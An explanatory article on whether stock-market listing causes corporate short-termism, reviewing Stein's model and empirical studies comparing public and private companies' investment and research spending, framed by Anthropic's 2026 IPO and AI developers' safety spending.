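# Short-termism in public and private companies, and what it implies for safety spending at AI developers

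## What short-termism means and why a stock listing might cause it

Short-termism, which economists also call managerial myopia, means passing up investments that are worth more than they cost in order to improve near-term results. Critics have long blamed the stock market for it. Once a company is listed, anyone can check its share price on any working day, and its managers often have personal reasons to want that price high now. Many academic economists have doubted that listing causes short-termism, and some think it helps companies invest more. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported critics' view that the listing will test the company's commitment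 to put safety ahead of commercial success. Economic research on ordinary companies can help assess whether they are right.

### Public companies, private companies and their owners

A public (or listed) company's shares trade on a stock exchange. A private (or unlisted) company's shares do not, no matter who holds them. A private company becomes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

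*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) estimates that 3,716 of some 5.7 million US companies were listed on a US exchange in 2010. Most of the others are tiny, but they included 86.4% of companies with 500 or more employees and made an estimated 52.8% of the country's non-residential fixed investment. Outsiders know little about how private companies invest, because a private company does not have to file public accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, unless it has issued public bonds or has more than 2,000 shareholders (500 until April 2012). Public companies must file accounts every quarter, though the SEC (2026) proposed in May 2026 to let them choose half-yearly reports instead.

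Private companies have owners with very different interests. The most common are founders and families. Asker and colleagues calculate that among the larger companies in a 2003 Federal Reserve survey of small private businesses, 94.1% had fewer than ten shareholders and 83.2% were run by their controlling shareholder. An owner who runs the company and cuts a good project bears most of the loss herself. By contrast, chief executives in their sample of public companies owned an average of 3.1% of the shares, with a median of 0.66%.

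Venture investors buy stakes in young companies and make their money when those companies list or are sold. A venture-backed company has no share price on an exchange, but it typically has to sell new shares every year or two at a price that depends on how outsiders judge its progress, so its managers have good reason to care about its current valuation. A buyout fund buys the whole of an established company, usually with borrowed money that the company itself must repay, and sells it some years later. The debt payments compete with investment for cash, a pressure that a family company with little debt doesn't face.

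A finding that family companies invest patiently would not show that companies backed by venture capital or owned by buyout funds do the same. This matters for AI developers, which have grown with outside investors' money and were never much like family businesses.

### Telling a short-termist cut from a sensible one

Suppose a project costs $10 million this year and will pay back $12 million next year, and investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk. The $12 million is then worth about $10.9 million today. A manager who cancels the project raises this year's profit but destroys about $0.9 million of value, which is short-termism. If the project would pay back only $10.5 million, that payback would be worth about $9.5 million today, less than the project costs, and a careful manager should cancel it.

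Canceling a wasteful project and canceling a good one can look exactly alike in this year's accounts. Much of the empirical dispute is therefore about whether a company that cut spending and raised profit lost something worth having. The economist Steven Kaplan found in 1988 that companies taken over in leveraged buyouts reduced both current costs and investment compared with other companies. Michael Jensen, another economist, would read this as cutting waste. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, answered that the companies probably cut some good projects too, including ones that accountants record as operating costs. For example, a company that stops pricing low to win customers will have higher margins at once, and an observer could mistake the change for better management.

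### How accounting rules treat research

US accounting rules make some kinds of investment far more tempting to cut than others. A company that pays $10 million for a building that will last twenty years records an asset and charges about $0.5 million a year against profit, but if it spends $10 million on researchers' salaries, it deducts the full amount from this year's profit. The rule for research dates from 1974, and the accounting firm KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) describes what it covers. Wages, materials and research that the company pays others to do are all immediate expenses. Companies record reusable laboratory equipment as an asset and spread its cost over several years, but they expense equipment immediately if it has no use beyond one project. The work needed to win regulatory approval for a new product generally counts as research too, however likely approval is.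 Software has separate rules, under which companies do treat some development costs as assets, so an AI developer's accounts need more careful reading than a drug company's.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, had a reasonable argument for this. *Accounting for Computer Software Development Costs* (Kaplan and Sandino, 2001) recounts that its members considered the future benefits of research uncertain and impossible to measure with reasonable confidence. Under the international standards, according to KPMG, companies also expense research immediately but must treat development spending as an asset when it meets certain criteria. In December 2024 FASB asked for comments on whether it should reopen the question. Its *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025) summarises the 43 letters it received, which showed little support for treating more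 internally generated intangibles as assets. Investors wanted to keep the present treatment of research, with a more detailed breakdown of the spending, which suggests that they do not find the rule misleading.

They may be right. American companies disclose their total research expense, and any analyst can add it back to profit. But the analyst cannot easily tell whether the total is the right amount, or which projects a manager has quietly underfunded.

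Stein gives one suggestive case of accounting changing behaviour. In 1980 Analog Devices, a listed semiconductor company, set up a subsidiary to finance young technology companies. As long as its stakes in them stayed unchanged, Analog's income statement left out their yearly losses. A change in accounting standards in 1985 brought those losses into the statement, and they averaged 18% of Analog's profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while research inside Analog kept growing briskly. This is one company with no comparison, and investment may have fallen because the ventures did worse than expected.

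### Stein's model

Before 1989, the standard reply to complaints about short-termism was that cutting good projects would not raise a company's share price. Investors would notice the cuts and mark the shares down, so a manager who cared about the share price would keep the projects. Jensen argued in 1986 that the problem arises mainly when managers own little stock and receive bonuses tied to accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what moves share prices. Stein accepted that investors are rational and are not fooled on average, but showed that managers can still cut good projects.

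In his model a company has "natural" earnings, meaning what it would earn if nobody tampered with its investment. These have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a passing part, which is noise. Neither the manager nor the investors can see the two parts separately. The manager can, however, add to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. Stein does not mean a bank loan. She skips a project, or sells an asset before it has ripened, and the company earns less next year as a result. So

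reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

where b is the amount borrowed this year and c(b) is what it will cost next year. The first dollar costs 1 + r, where r is the return investors require, because the manager gives up the weakest worthwhile project first. Each further dollar costs more. Any borrowing beyond zero therefore makes the company worth less.

Investors look at reported earnings and try to work out the lasting part. For every dollar by which earnings surprise them, they raise their forecast for each future year by α₀ dollars, a number between 0 and 1. It depends on k, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise:

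α₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

When earnings are mostly noise, investors learn little from one good year, so α₀ is close to zero. An extra dollar of reported earnings raises their forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars, which adds α₀/r dollars to the value of the shares.

The manager sells a fraction π of her shares at today's price and keeps the rest. Stein also lets π stand for the chance that a takeover forces her to sell, for pay that depends on the share price, or for the company's need to issue new shares. π can differ a good deal between countries. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine corporate objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last.

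Now consider one more dollar of borrowing. The company pays out all its earnings as dividends, so the manager collects the dollar today. She also gains πα₀/r on the shares she sells. Next year she bears the cost only on the shares she has kept, which in today's money is (1 − π) × c′(b)/(1 + r), where c′(b) is the cost of the last dollar borrowed. She goes on borrowing until the gain and the cost are equal:

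c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and she borrows nothing. She borrows more as π rises and as investors put more weight on current earnings. One can read c′(b) as one plus the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which the manager will approve a project.

For example, suppose r is 10%, the manager sells 5% of her shares, and α₀ is 0.2. The formula then gives a c′(b) of about 1.27, so she rejects any project that returns less than 27%, even though every project that returns more than 10% is worth doing. Suppose also that she can fund five projects a year at $1 million each. For simplicity, the dollar figures treat her as owning the whole company; a smaller holding would shrink all her gains and losses in proportion. Cancelling any one project brings her $1 million in dividends and another $0.1 million on the shares she sells, for a total of $1.10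 million.

| Payback next year | Worth to the company today | Worth to the manager today | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.15m | $1.05m | $0.99m | cancel |
| $1.20m | $1.09m | $1.04m | cancel |
| $1.25m | $1.14m | $1.08m | cancel |
| $1.30m | $1.18m | $1.12m | fund |
| $1.40m | $1.27m | $1.21m | fund |

Every year, then, she adds $3 million to earnings by cancelling three projects, and the company goes without the $3.6 million that the three cancelled the year before would have paid. If natural earnings are $20 million, it reports $19.4 million. Investors know she does this, so they add back $0.6 million and correctly put natural earnings at $20 million.

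She doesn't stop because she would lose about $0.2 million by doing so. Suppose that one year she funds all five. The company still lacks last year's $3.6 million, so it reports $16.4 million. Investors cannot see that she has changed her behavior, so they add back the usual $0.6 million and conclude that natural earnings have slipped to $17 million. They lower their forecast by $0.6 million a year (0.2 times the $3 million surprise), which takes $6 million off the value of the shares. She loses $0.3 million on the 5% she sells and $3 million in dividends. In return, the company earns an extra $3.6 million next year, and her part of that is worth about $3.1 million today.

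The manager would have the same incentive to cancel projects even if investors trusted her to fund them all. Cancelling three would then raise the company's market value by $6 million, and she would gain exactly as much as she does now. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, a company whose manager could commit to never cancelling a good project would be worth $200 million (earnings of $20 million a year at 10%). This company is worth $194 million, and no one gains the $6 million difference.

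The model is more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size. Raising π from 0.05 to 0.2 in the example pushes the hurdle rate to about 92%, which is unrealistically high. The model does suggest which companies should feel more pressure. Stein expects start-ups to feel less, because current earnings reveal very little about the future of a company whose product does not exist yet. But a company that must keep issuing new shares has a high π, and many start-ups are in that position. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger. Some pressure remains even when investors ignore current earnings. With α₀ at zero, the formula still sets c′(b) at (1 + r)/(1 − π), because a manager who is about to sell collects this year's dividend and leaves part of the later cost to the buyer.

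This argument depends on investors being unable to see the borrowing. Stein therefore thinks managers are least likely to cut plant and equipment, because a new factory is hard to hide. His own examples are investments that are harder to see, such as extra staff time for clients or low prices that build a customer base. Asker and colleagues relax this condition by letting investors see exactly how much the company invests, but not how much it should invest. Managers in their model still invest too little.

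Stein's argument also explains why share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, a pattern often cited as evidence against short-termism. Jensen took it to mean that managers have no reason to hold back. But if managers demand too high a return before approving a project, each announcement is unusually good news, and prices should rise even more.

Two later models complicate this picture. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) considers a company that suffers a bad shock, when only its manager knows whether the damage will last. Managers whose trouble is temporary deliberately underinvest to raise earnings and signal their strength. Underinvesting still hurts the company, but investors may learn something true from it, which never happens in Stein's model. In *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008), a manager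 can work on either sales growth or profit margins. If investors are focused on growth, a manager who cares about the share price will pursue growth. The effect of market pressure therefore depends on which measure investors focus on, and it need not be cost cutting.

### Why listed companies might invest more

A listing can also encourage investment. The most obvious reason to list is to raise money more cheaply, which makes more projects worth doing. A project that returns 12% is worth funding if capital costs 10%, but not if it costs 14%. Private companies do seem to pay more for capital. Asker and colleagues cite research that found higher borrowing costs at private British companies than at public ones.

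Spreading risk has the same effect. A founder with her whole fortune in one company may turn down a gamble that is good on average because she could not bear to lose that fortune. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies can accept the risk. In a summary of their paper for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Asker and colleagues list this risk sharing among the benefits of being public, along with lower financing costs and the chance to hire better people.

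A less flattering theory also predicts that listed companies will invest more, and in fact too much. Managers who own 1% of a company may enjoy running a bigger one, while other shareholders pay for most of the expansion. Economists call this empire-building. Shareholders could stop it, but many have small stakes that are easy to sell, and prefer to leave at the first sign of trouble. One study that Asker and colleagues cite found that public companies overuse corporate jets compared with similar private ones. Jensen welcomed takeover threats and the heavy debts of a buyout because they disciplined such managers. On this account, the same pressure that Stein feared would bring investment down towards the right level.

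Comparing how much public and private companies invest therefore cannot show whether listed companies are short-termist, even if researchers agreed on which invest more. Studies of US data have found both that listed companies invest less and that they invest more. If listed companies do invest less, their managers may be short-termist, or the managers of private companies may be the empire-builders. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist tried to separate underinvestment from empire-building in *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?*, an early version of the same study. One of their tests looked at responsiveness to investment opportunities, which is how much a company's investment rises when its prospects improve, as measured by sales growth or a similar signal. Short-termist managers should respond weakly, but so should managers who merely want a quiet life, so this test does not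 isolate short-termism either.

### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to list, and those that do were different to begin with. In the data that Asker and colleagues used, the average public company had assets of $2,869 million and the average private one had $13.5 million. The ratio between the medians was even larger, at $392 million to $1.2 million. A raw comparison of the two groups would mostly compare big companies with small ones. This selection problem goes beyond size. A company may list because it is about to expand, so its investment will rise afterwards however the stock market affects its managers. Or the founders may sell when the company's best years are over, and its investment will then fall.

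The simplest remedy is matching, which means comparing each public company with a similar private one. Asker and colleagues chose the private company closest in total assets within the same narrow industry, and accepted the match only if neither company was more than twice the size of the other. The method's weakness is that researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. Two software companies with equal assets may have different plans, and those plans may be why one of them listed.

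An instrumental variable addresses this hidden part. The researcher looks for a factor that makes a listing more or less likely but has no other influence on investment, and then uses only the differences in listing that the factor produces. Asker and colleagues used the supply of start-up funding, which varies between US states and over time. The method fails if the factor also affects investment in another way or is linked to something else that does. For example, if start-up money flows to states where business prospects are improving, companies there would invest more anyway.

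Some studies use natural experiments, in which an outside event or rule change alters some companies' situation for reasons unrelated to their own plans. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) uses mergers between brokerage firms. Such a merger can change which analysts follow a company, and therefore the profit forecast it has to meet, without the company having done anything.

Researchers can also compare companies just above and just below a threshold. For example, US companies with more than 2,000 shareholders must publish accounts. A company with 1,990 shareholders and one with 2,010 should be much alike except for this duty, so a sharp difference in their investment would suggest that the duty caused it. The result applies only to companies near the threshold, and the method fails if managers can steer their companies to one side, as they might here by limiting who may buy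 shares. But steering can also be informative. If far more companies land just above an earnings target than just below it, the pattern is unlikely to be chance and suggests that managers steered their results to meet the target.

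## Matched US firms and the finding that listed companies invest less

The main evidence that listed companies underinvest is a study by Asker and colleagues, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2015. They could compare public and private companies on a large scale because the firm Sageworks had begun collecting the accounts of private American companies.

### The Sageworks data

Sageworks, which started in 2000, gets its data from accounting firms, which send in the accounts of all their unlisted corporate clients. Most of the largest national accounting firms take part, as do hundreds of regional ones, but relatively few of the local accountants who serve the smallest businesses do, so the database leans towards larger private companies. This suited the researchers, who needed private companies large enough to compare with listed ones. They dropped banks, utilities, non-profits,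 companies whose accounts did not add up and companies with fewer than three consecutive years of data. That left 99,040 private and 4,360 listed companies, whose investment they followed from 2002 to 2011.

Sageworks masks the companies' names, so researchers cannot look up who owns them. When a company drops out of the data, researchers cannot tell whether it went public, failed or changed its accountant. The database also omits research spending and does not separate spending on new capacity from spending on buying other companies.

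Matching on size and industry produced 11,372 yearly observations on each side, from 2,595 listed companies and 1,476 private ones. A private company could be matched with several listed companies. The two groups were close in size, with median assets of $73.8 million for the listed companies and $63.8 million for the private ones. But to find private companies as big as the listed ones, the researchers had to use mostly very small listed companies, about 71% of which were in the smallest tenth of all listed companies.

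Their main measure of investment is the year's increase in land, buildings and equipment, before depreciation, divided by the company's total assets at the start of the year. They use sales growth to measure investment opportunities. Economists more often use Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, but private companies have no observable market value.

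### The gap in investment and in responsiveness

Private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year on average, and the matched listed companies 3.7%. Private companies were ahead in eight of the ten years. The exceptions were 2009, when both groups cut back sharply, and 2011. The gap survives other ways of choosing and measuring, though its size varies a good deal:

| Comparison | Private | Listed |
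|---|---|---|
| All companies, unmatched | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Matched on industry and size | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Matched on industry, size and age | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Matched on industry, size, profitability, sales growth, debt and cash | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Matched on industry and size, counting intangible assets such as goodwill | 12.0% | 7.4% |

The difference between these averages comes from the heavy investors. The median private company invested 1.6% of its assets and the median listed company 1.5%. At the 95th percentile, private companies invested 35.8% and listed ones 22.3%. Companies tend to invest in bursts, so this pattern isn't suspicious, but it means the finding applies to large expansions and hardly at all to routine spending.

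The second finding is that listed companies respond less to investment opportunities. When a private company's sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, its investment rose by about 1.2% of assets (a coefficient of 0.118), compared with about 0.3% for a matched listed company (0.027). A private company with $70 million of assets would invest about $830,000 more in a year when its sales grew 10 points faster, and a listed one about $190,000 more. This test compares each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences in how much companies invest cannot produce the result.

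Sales growth is an imperfect measure of investment opportunities, because higher sales also bring in cash. Private companies that are short of cash may invest after a good year because they can then afford to. Asker and colleagues reply that in separate work two of them found no sign of such constraints among large private companies in Sageworks. They also repeated the test with a Tobin's Q calculated from the listed companies in each industry, and with one predicted from each company's own accounts. Listed companies' investment was less responsive to both measures.

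The result does not extend to the biggest companies. The coefficient was 0.162 among the largest tenth of listed companies, higher than for the matched private companies, and around 0.04 among the rest. Anthropic is clearly large enough to belong in that top tenth. Listed companies also had coefficients above 0.1 in the 1970s. The figure fell below 0.05 in the 1980s and has stayed there, so being listed cannot by itself make investment sluggish. Either market pressure has grown since the 1970s or different kinds of companies now list.

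### Where share prices react most to earnings

To distinguish short-termism from managers' preference for a quiet life, Asker and colleagues used a prediction from Stein's model, in which managers cut more projects when investors put more weight on current earnings. Listed companies' investment should then be most sluggish in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news.

They measured that reaction for 30 industry groups in each year. For each quarterly announcement, they took the earnings surprise, which is earnings per share minus the median analyst forecast, and the share's return over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for company size. The earnings response coefficient is how much the return rises for each unit of earnings surprise. They then assigned every company its industry's coefficient, including private companies, which have no share price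 to protect. If industries with high coefficients simply had better growth prospects or younger companies, private companies in those industries should behave differently too.

In an industry where share prices did not react to earnings news, the estimated responsiveness of investment was 0.113 for private companies and 0.091 for listed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. As the earnings response coefficient rose, responsiveness stayed about the same for private companies but fell for listed ones. At a coefficient of 0.2, the estimates imply a responsiveness of about 0.12 for private companies and 0.02 for listed ones.

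This pattern is the study's best evidence for short-termism, because there is no reason to expect it if managers prefer a quiet life. But the evidence is statistically weaker than it appears from the paper's margins of error, which do not account for all companies in an industry sharing one coefficient each year. The test effectively compares a few dozen industries over a decade. When the researchers divided companies into 48 industry groups, the pattern remained but narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They also found that listed companies were less responsive if short-term institutional investors held more of their shares, or if the companies habitually met or beat analysts' forecasts.

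### State taxes and owners who cashed out

Changes in state corporate taxes make it possible to study how companies respond to investment opportunities without having to measure those opportunities. A tax cut lets a company keep more of the profit from any project, so some projects become worth doing. The sample period included 27 cuts and 13 increases across 20 states. Kentucky, for example, cut its rate from 8.25% to 7% in 2005. Private companies invested more after cuts and less after increases, while listed companies barely reacted.

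Many listed companies operate in several states, so a tax change at home affects only part of their profits. That probably doesn't explain their weak response, because listed companies that operated in a single state barely reacted either. Private businesses that do not pay corporate income tax, such as partnerships, showed no significant response, which suggests the results aren't due to states cutting taxes when local business was about to improve anyway. The size of the estimate is harder to believe, because it implies that an average tax cut of 0.55 percentage points raised private companies' investment by 2.3% of assets, about a third of what they normally invest in a year. The difference between private and listed companies is also statistically significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

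Asker and colleagues also followed companies from private to public ownership. Most companies list to raise money for expansion, which would hide any rise in short-termism, so they looked for companies that listed only to let existing owners cash out. They found 90 between 1990 and 2007, including United Parcel Service, Dollar Tree and Weight Watchers. After the IPO, these companies' capital spending fell by about 0.9% of assets a year, and its responsiveness to sales growth fell from 0.081 to 0.018. Their spending had been more responsive than that of similar public companies before they listed, but was indistinguishable from it afterwards.

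This test does not use Sageworks, and it removes any fixed difference between companies that list and companies that don't. But the owners chose when to sell, and may have sold because the company's best opportunities had passed. Before their IPOs, some of the 90 were also subsidiaries of listed companies rather than ordinary private companies, including Lucent (owned by AT&T), Agilent (Hewlett-Packard) and Conoco (DuPont). The researchers acknowledge that an IPO is not a natural experiment and do not claim that listing caused the change.

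Their remaining check uses an instrumental variable. For each company, they counted how many companies in its state received a first round of venture capital two years after it was founded, relative to the number of young companies there. Companies founded where venture capital was plentiful were more likely to be listed decades later. Using only this variation, they estimate that listed companies were again much less responsive and invested 3.8 percentage points less than private ones, though the 3.8-point estimate is imprecise. The gap in time makes the test more credible, because the median company in it was 22 years old and a state's supply of venture capital changes greatly over two decades. But venture capital may also affect what kind of company gets built. If it favors businesses that rely more on ideas than on factories, those businesses will always invest less in buildings and equipment,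 whether or not they are listed.

### The missing research spending

Because Sageworks has no figures for research spending, the comparison of investment levels excludes it for both listed and private companies. A listed drug developer that spends $30 million on trials and $1 million on equipment counts as having invested $1 million. Matching companies by industry only partly corrects for this, since the industry code for medicine manufacturing covers vitamin producers as well as biotechnology companies.

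The matched listed companies held 29% of their assets in cash, against 13% for the private ones, and lost money on average even before depreciation. Their accumulated losses averaged more than their total assets. Companies that rely on investors' money while they develop a product have accounts like these, but so do failing companies, and the averages do not distinguish between the two.

Asker and colleagues address the omission of research spending with a test that deliberately favors listed companies. They added research to listed companies' investment, left private companies' research at zero, and checked whether listed companies then looked as responsive to investment opportunities as private ones. The gap in responsiveness shrank only from 0.091 to 0.082. To close the remaining gap, private companies would have to cut research when their opportunities improved, which seems unlikely.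 This is a good answer on responsiveness, but they report no such test for the level of investment, where omitting research is a bigger problem.

The 90 cash-out IPOs provide the study's only direct evidence on research before and after listing. Capital and research spending together fell by 1.5% of assets, and capital spending alone fell by 0.9%, which implies that research fell by roughly 0.6% of assets. The sample is weak evidence about research-intensive businesses because it includes companies such as Eskimo Pie and Linens n Things, which presumably never spent much on research. *The Long and the Short of It*, a study of US tax returns that do record research, finds the opposite, that listed companies invest more overall and particularly in research.

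### How typical the private companies are

The most serious challenge concerns the sample of private companies. Bogachek, Bonacchi and Zarowin (2026), in *Does Stock Market Listing Really Constrain Corporate Investment*, used data from several European countries, where private companies must disclose their accounts. They found that listed companies invested more than private ones and responded more to investment opportunities. They suspected that Sageworks contains too many successful private companies that raise outside capital to pay for investment. When they selected European private companies in a similar way, the result reversed, and private companies appeared to invest more and respond more to opportunities, as in the American study.

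Asker and colleagues anticipated a version of this criticism. Accounting firms supply the data for all their unlisted corporate clients, so a company cannot choose to appear because it has had a good year. But the clients may still be unusual, because an American private company that never borrows or looks for investors has less reason to pay an accounting firm to prepare full accounts.

Companies in the basic matched sample still differed in profitability. Private companies earned an average of 11.1% on their assets before depreciation, while listed companies lost 2.8%. Asker and colleagues therefore also matched companies on profitability, sales growth, debt and cash, in addition to size and industry, which brought average returns to 7.5% for private companies and 8.7% for listed ones. The investment gap fell from 3.1 to 2.3 percentage points, and to 1.5 after adjusting for the remaining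 differences in profitability and sales growth. Listed companies were still less responsive, though that gap narrowed from 0.091 to 0.078. Private companies' better performance therefore accounts for a good part of the difference in investment levels but little of the difference in responsiveness.

The European evidence mainly undermines the headline comparison, in which private companies invest nearly twice as much as listed ones. The criticism by Bogachek and colleagues applies less to the IPO results, because the 90 IPOs did not come from Sageworks. It also applies less to the earnings-news test, where the listed companies' behavior varied by industry. An unusually successful group of private companies would not by itself produce that variation.

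### Growth stage and acquisitions

Asker and colleagues matched companies on age to test whether the private ones invested more simply because they were younger, since young companies tend to expand faster and adopt new technology more readily. The gap in investment widened to 5.5 percentage points, and the gap in responsiveness was 0.080. Matching instead on the ratio of retained earnings to assets, which tends to be low in companies that are still growing, gave a gap in responsiveness of 0.070.

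Neither test supports the growth-stage explanation, but the age test is less independent than it sounds. Sageworks does not record founding dates, so the researchers took them from another database where they could identify a unique match by postcode and industry. They predicted the ages of the remaining companies from industry and size, the same characteristics they had already used for matching. The paper is also inconsistent about which group was older. Its text describes the matched private companies as younger, but its table gives them an average age of 36 years, against 30 for the listed ones.

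Acquisitions could also distort the comparison. A listed company can pay for a takeover with its own shares, which a private company usually cannot do, so listed companies may rely more on acquisitions to grow. A study that counted only new buildings and equipment would then understate their investment. Asker and colleagues avoid this in their main comparison by measuring the increase in fixed assets, which includes assets gained through acquisitions. When they also counted goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, the gap grew to 4.6 points.

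The IPO test lacks this protection, since it counts capital spending and research but not takeovers. Some of the 90 companies may have switched to takeovers once they had listed shares to pay with. Their investment would then appear to fall even if they were expanding as fast as before.

### Restraint or myopia

Even if the gap is real, it may arise because private companies invest too much. Asker and colleagues tested for this by comparing private companies with different legal forms. A sole proprietor owns the whole business and so has no other shareholders' money to waste. If managers of other private companies were distorting investment, their companies should respond to opportunities differently from sole proprietorships, but the researchers found no significant difference. This is evidence against a distortion caused by conflicts between managers and owners, but it doesn't rule out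 owners expanding too eagerly with their own money.

The wider argument works by elimination. *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, a summary Asker and Ljungqvist wrote for their university, lists age, growth stage, tax, accounting choices, size, cash and debt among the explanations they had ruled out. Asker concludes that differences in ownership, and the conflicts of interest that come with them, are the leading candidates. The earnings-news test then points to short-termism as the relevant conflict. But none of the tests measures what the missing projects would have earned, so the study cannot show directly that listed companies turned down investments worth more than they cost. Asker and colleagues also cite research finding that American manufacturers did not become more productive after leaving the stock market. One would expect some improvement if short-termism had been keeping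 them from making good investments.

Evidence from Japan makes restraint more plausible, at least there. *Under pressure* (French, Fujitani and Yasuda, 2019) compared listed and unlisted Japanese companies from 2001 to 2017, a period of stagnation in which financial reforms encouraged companies to restructure. It found that listed companies disinvested, meaning they shed existing assets, 1.9% more than similar unlisted ones, and that their disinvestment was more sensitive to investment opportunities. In Stein's model, a short-termist manager may sell a good asset too early to raise this year's earnings, so more selling does not prove discipline. However, a manager who sold only to improve the accounts would have little reason to pay closer attention to the company's opportunities. The pattern also does not suggest that managers prefer a quiet life.

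The Japanese result also suggests that some of the American gap may come from listed companies shedding more assets, rather than from projects they failed to start. Asker and colleagues measure investment by the change in a company's fixed assets, so selling an old factory counts as negative investment. Asset sales cannot explain the fall in investment at the 90 companies whose owners cashed out, because there the researchers measured capital spending, which does not go down when a company sells a building.

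## Tax returns and gas wells, and the finding that listed companies invest more

Public and private American corporations both file tax returns, which record the research spending that Sageworks leaves out. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used these returns to compare the two groups across the whole economy. They found that both invest about equally in physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, but that public companies spend roughly 50% more on research relative to their assets. Research's share of investment is also 7.4 percentage points higher at public companies.

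### What the tax returns record

*The Long and the Short of It*, in its September 2018 draft, uses corporate tax returns for 2004 to 2015 from a random sample that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, draws for its statistics. The sample contains about 100,000 returns a year. It includes every corporation with at least $50 million in assets and a fraction of the smaller ones, weighted to represent all American corporations. A private company does not have to be successful to be included, so Bogachek and colleagues' complaint that Sageworks contains too many successful companies does not apply to these data.

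Companies with over $10 million in assets must tell the IRS whether they file annual accounts with the SEC and whether their voting shares trade publicly. The economists counted a company as public if it answered yes to either question or appeared in a standard database of listed companies. This rule is a little too broad. Unlisted companies with public bonds also file accounts with the SEC, so the public group may include some companies owned by buyout funds. By this count, public companies had 30% of corporate sales but made 45% of corporate investment and did 60% of the research.

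The returns show the physical property a company began using each year, grouped by the number of years over which it deducts the cost. The economists counted property with a life of three to seven years as short-term investment, and buildings, research and property with a life of at least ten years as long-term. In most of these years Congress allowed companies to deduct part of the cost early, and the returns do not break that part down by asset life, so the economists assumed that each company kept the mix of asset lives it had in 2005 to 2007, when the allowance had lapsed. Using only those three years gave similar results.

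### Making private companies count differently

The economists kept only non-financial corporations with assets between $1 million and $1 billion and revenue between $0.5 million and $1.5 billion, to avoid comparing very large companies with very small ones. Public companies in that range were still much larger than private ones, so they gave more weight to private companies whose size was more common among public companies in the same industry and year.

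Suppose half the public companies in an industry have sales above $100 million, but only 2% of the private ones do. The economists would then count each large private company 25 times and each small one about half a time, so that large companies make up half of the private group too. Unlike matching, this method keeps every private company in the comparison. The economists also gave bigger companies more weight in both groups, so the results would reflect where economic activity takes place. They then adjusted for remaining differences in age, assets, profit margin, interest payments, tax status and foreign operations.

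Reweighting makes the public and private groups alike in size and industry, but it defines industry by broad two-digit codes, which can put a drug developer in the same category as a paper mill. If the drug developers are mostly public and the paper mills mostly private, part of the gap in research spending only reflects what the companies make.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), checks the result by pairing each public company with one private company in a much narrower, five-digit industry. In this test, public companies' lead in research's share of investment fell from 8.7 points to 4.4. Their lead in research relative to physical assets fell from 33 points to 13 and was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance isn't surprising, because the test had less than a tenth of the observations.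 But the estimates also shrank by about half or more, which suggests that broad industry categories account for some of the gap.

### How the estimates changed between drafts

The economists circulated two drafts in 2018 before the *Journal of Public Economics* published the study in 2021. The lead of public companies changed as follows:

| Measure | March 2018 | September 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
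| Research relative to assets | over 300% higher | nearly 200% higher | roughly 50% higher |
| Research's share of investment | 8.7 points higher | 11.1 points higher | 7.4 points higher |
| Physical investment | higher, mainly in short-lived property | higher by 7.6% of physical assets | similar |

Every version found that public companies invest more in research than private ones, but the size of the gap changed, and the claim about physical investment disappeared. The September draft reported that total investment as a share of physical assets was 48.4 percentage points higher at public companies, and its abstract said that they "invest more overall". The published abstract says only that they invest more in research.

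These percentages are so large and unstable partly because of the choice of denominator. A software company that spends $8 million on research and owns $10 million of equipment has a ratio of 80%, while a manufacturer with the same research budget and $100 million of equipment has a ratio of 8%. A few companies with big research teams and hardly any equipment can therefore move the average a long way, even though the economists capped extreme values. Research's share of investment cannot exceed 100%, so this problem affects it less, and it varied much less between drafts.

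### Research spending before and after a listing

The September draft also followed 617 companies that went public between 2005 and 2014. After the IPO, the share of a company's investment that went to research rose by about 17 percentage points. The share showed no sign of rising in the years before the IPO. It jumped as soon as the company listed and was still higher ten years later, though the estimates for later years are less precise. Physical investment did not change detectably.

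The March draft put the increase at only 4 points. It covered over 2,800 IPOs and adjusted for industry, whereas the September draft compared each company with itself, which is better because it removes permanent differences between companies. But the 17-point figure seems to depend on the larger companies. When the economists kept only IPOs within the size range of their main comparison, about half the sample, total investment rose steeply but the share going to research did not rise.

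The same data include 558 companies that left the stock market but kept filing tax returns. On average, research's share of their investment fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the fall could easily be chance. Three of the economists nevertheless wrote in *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies "dramatically cut" this share after delisting, which their own estimate does not support. Physical investment did fall by a statistically significant amount, 5.3% of physical assets. Tax returns don't show whether a company has gone bankrupt, so some of these companies may have been in financial trouble.

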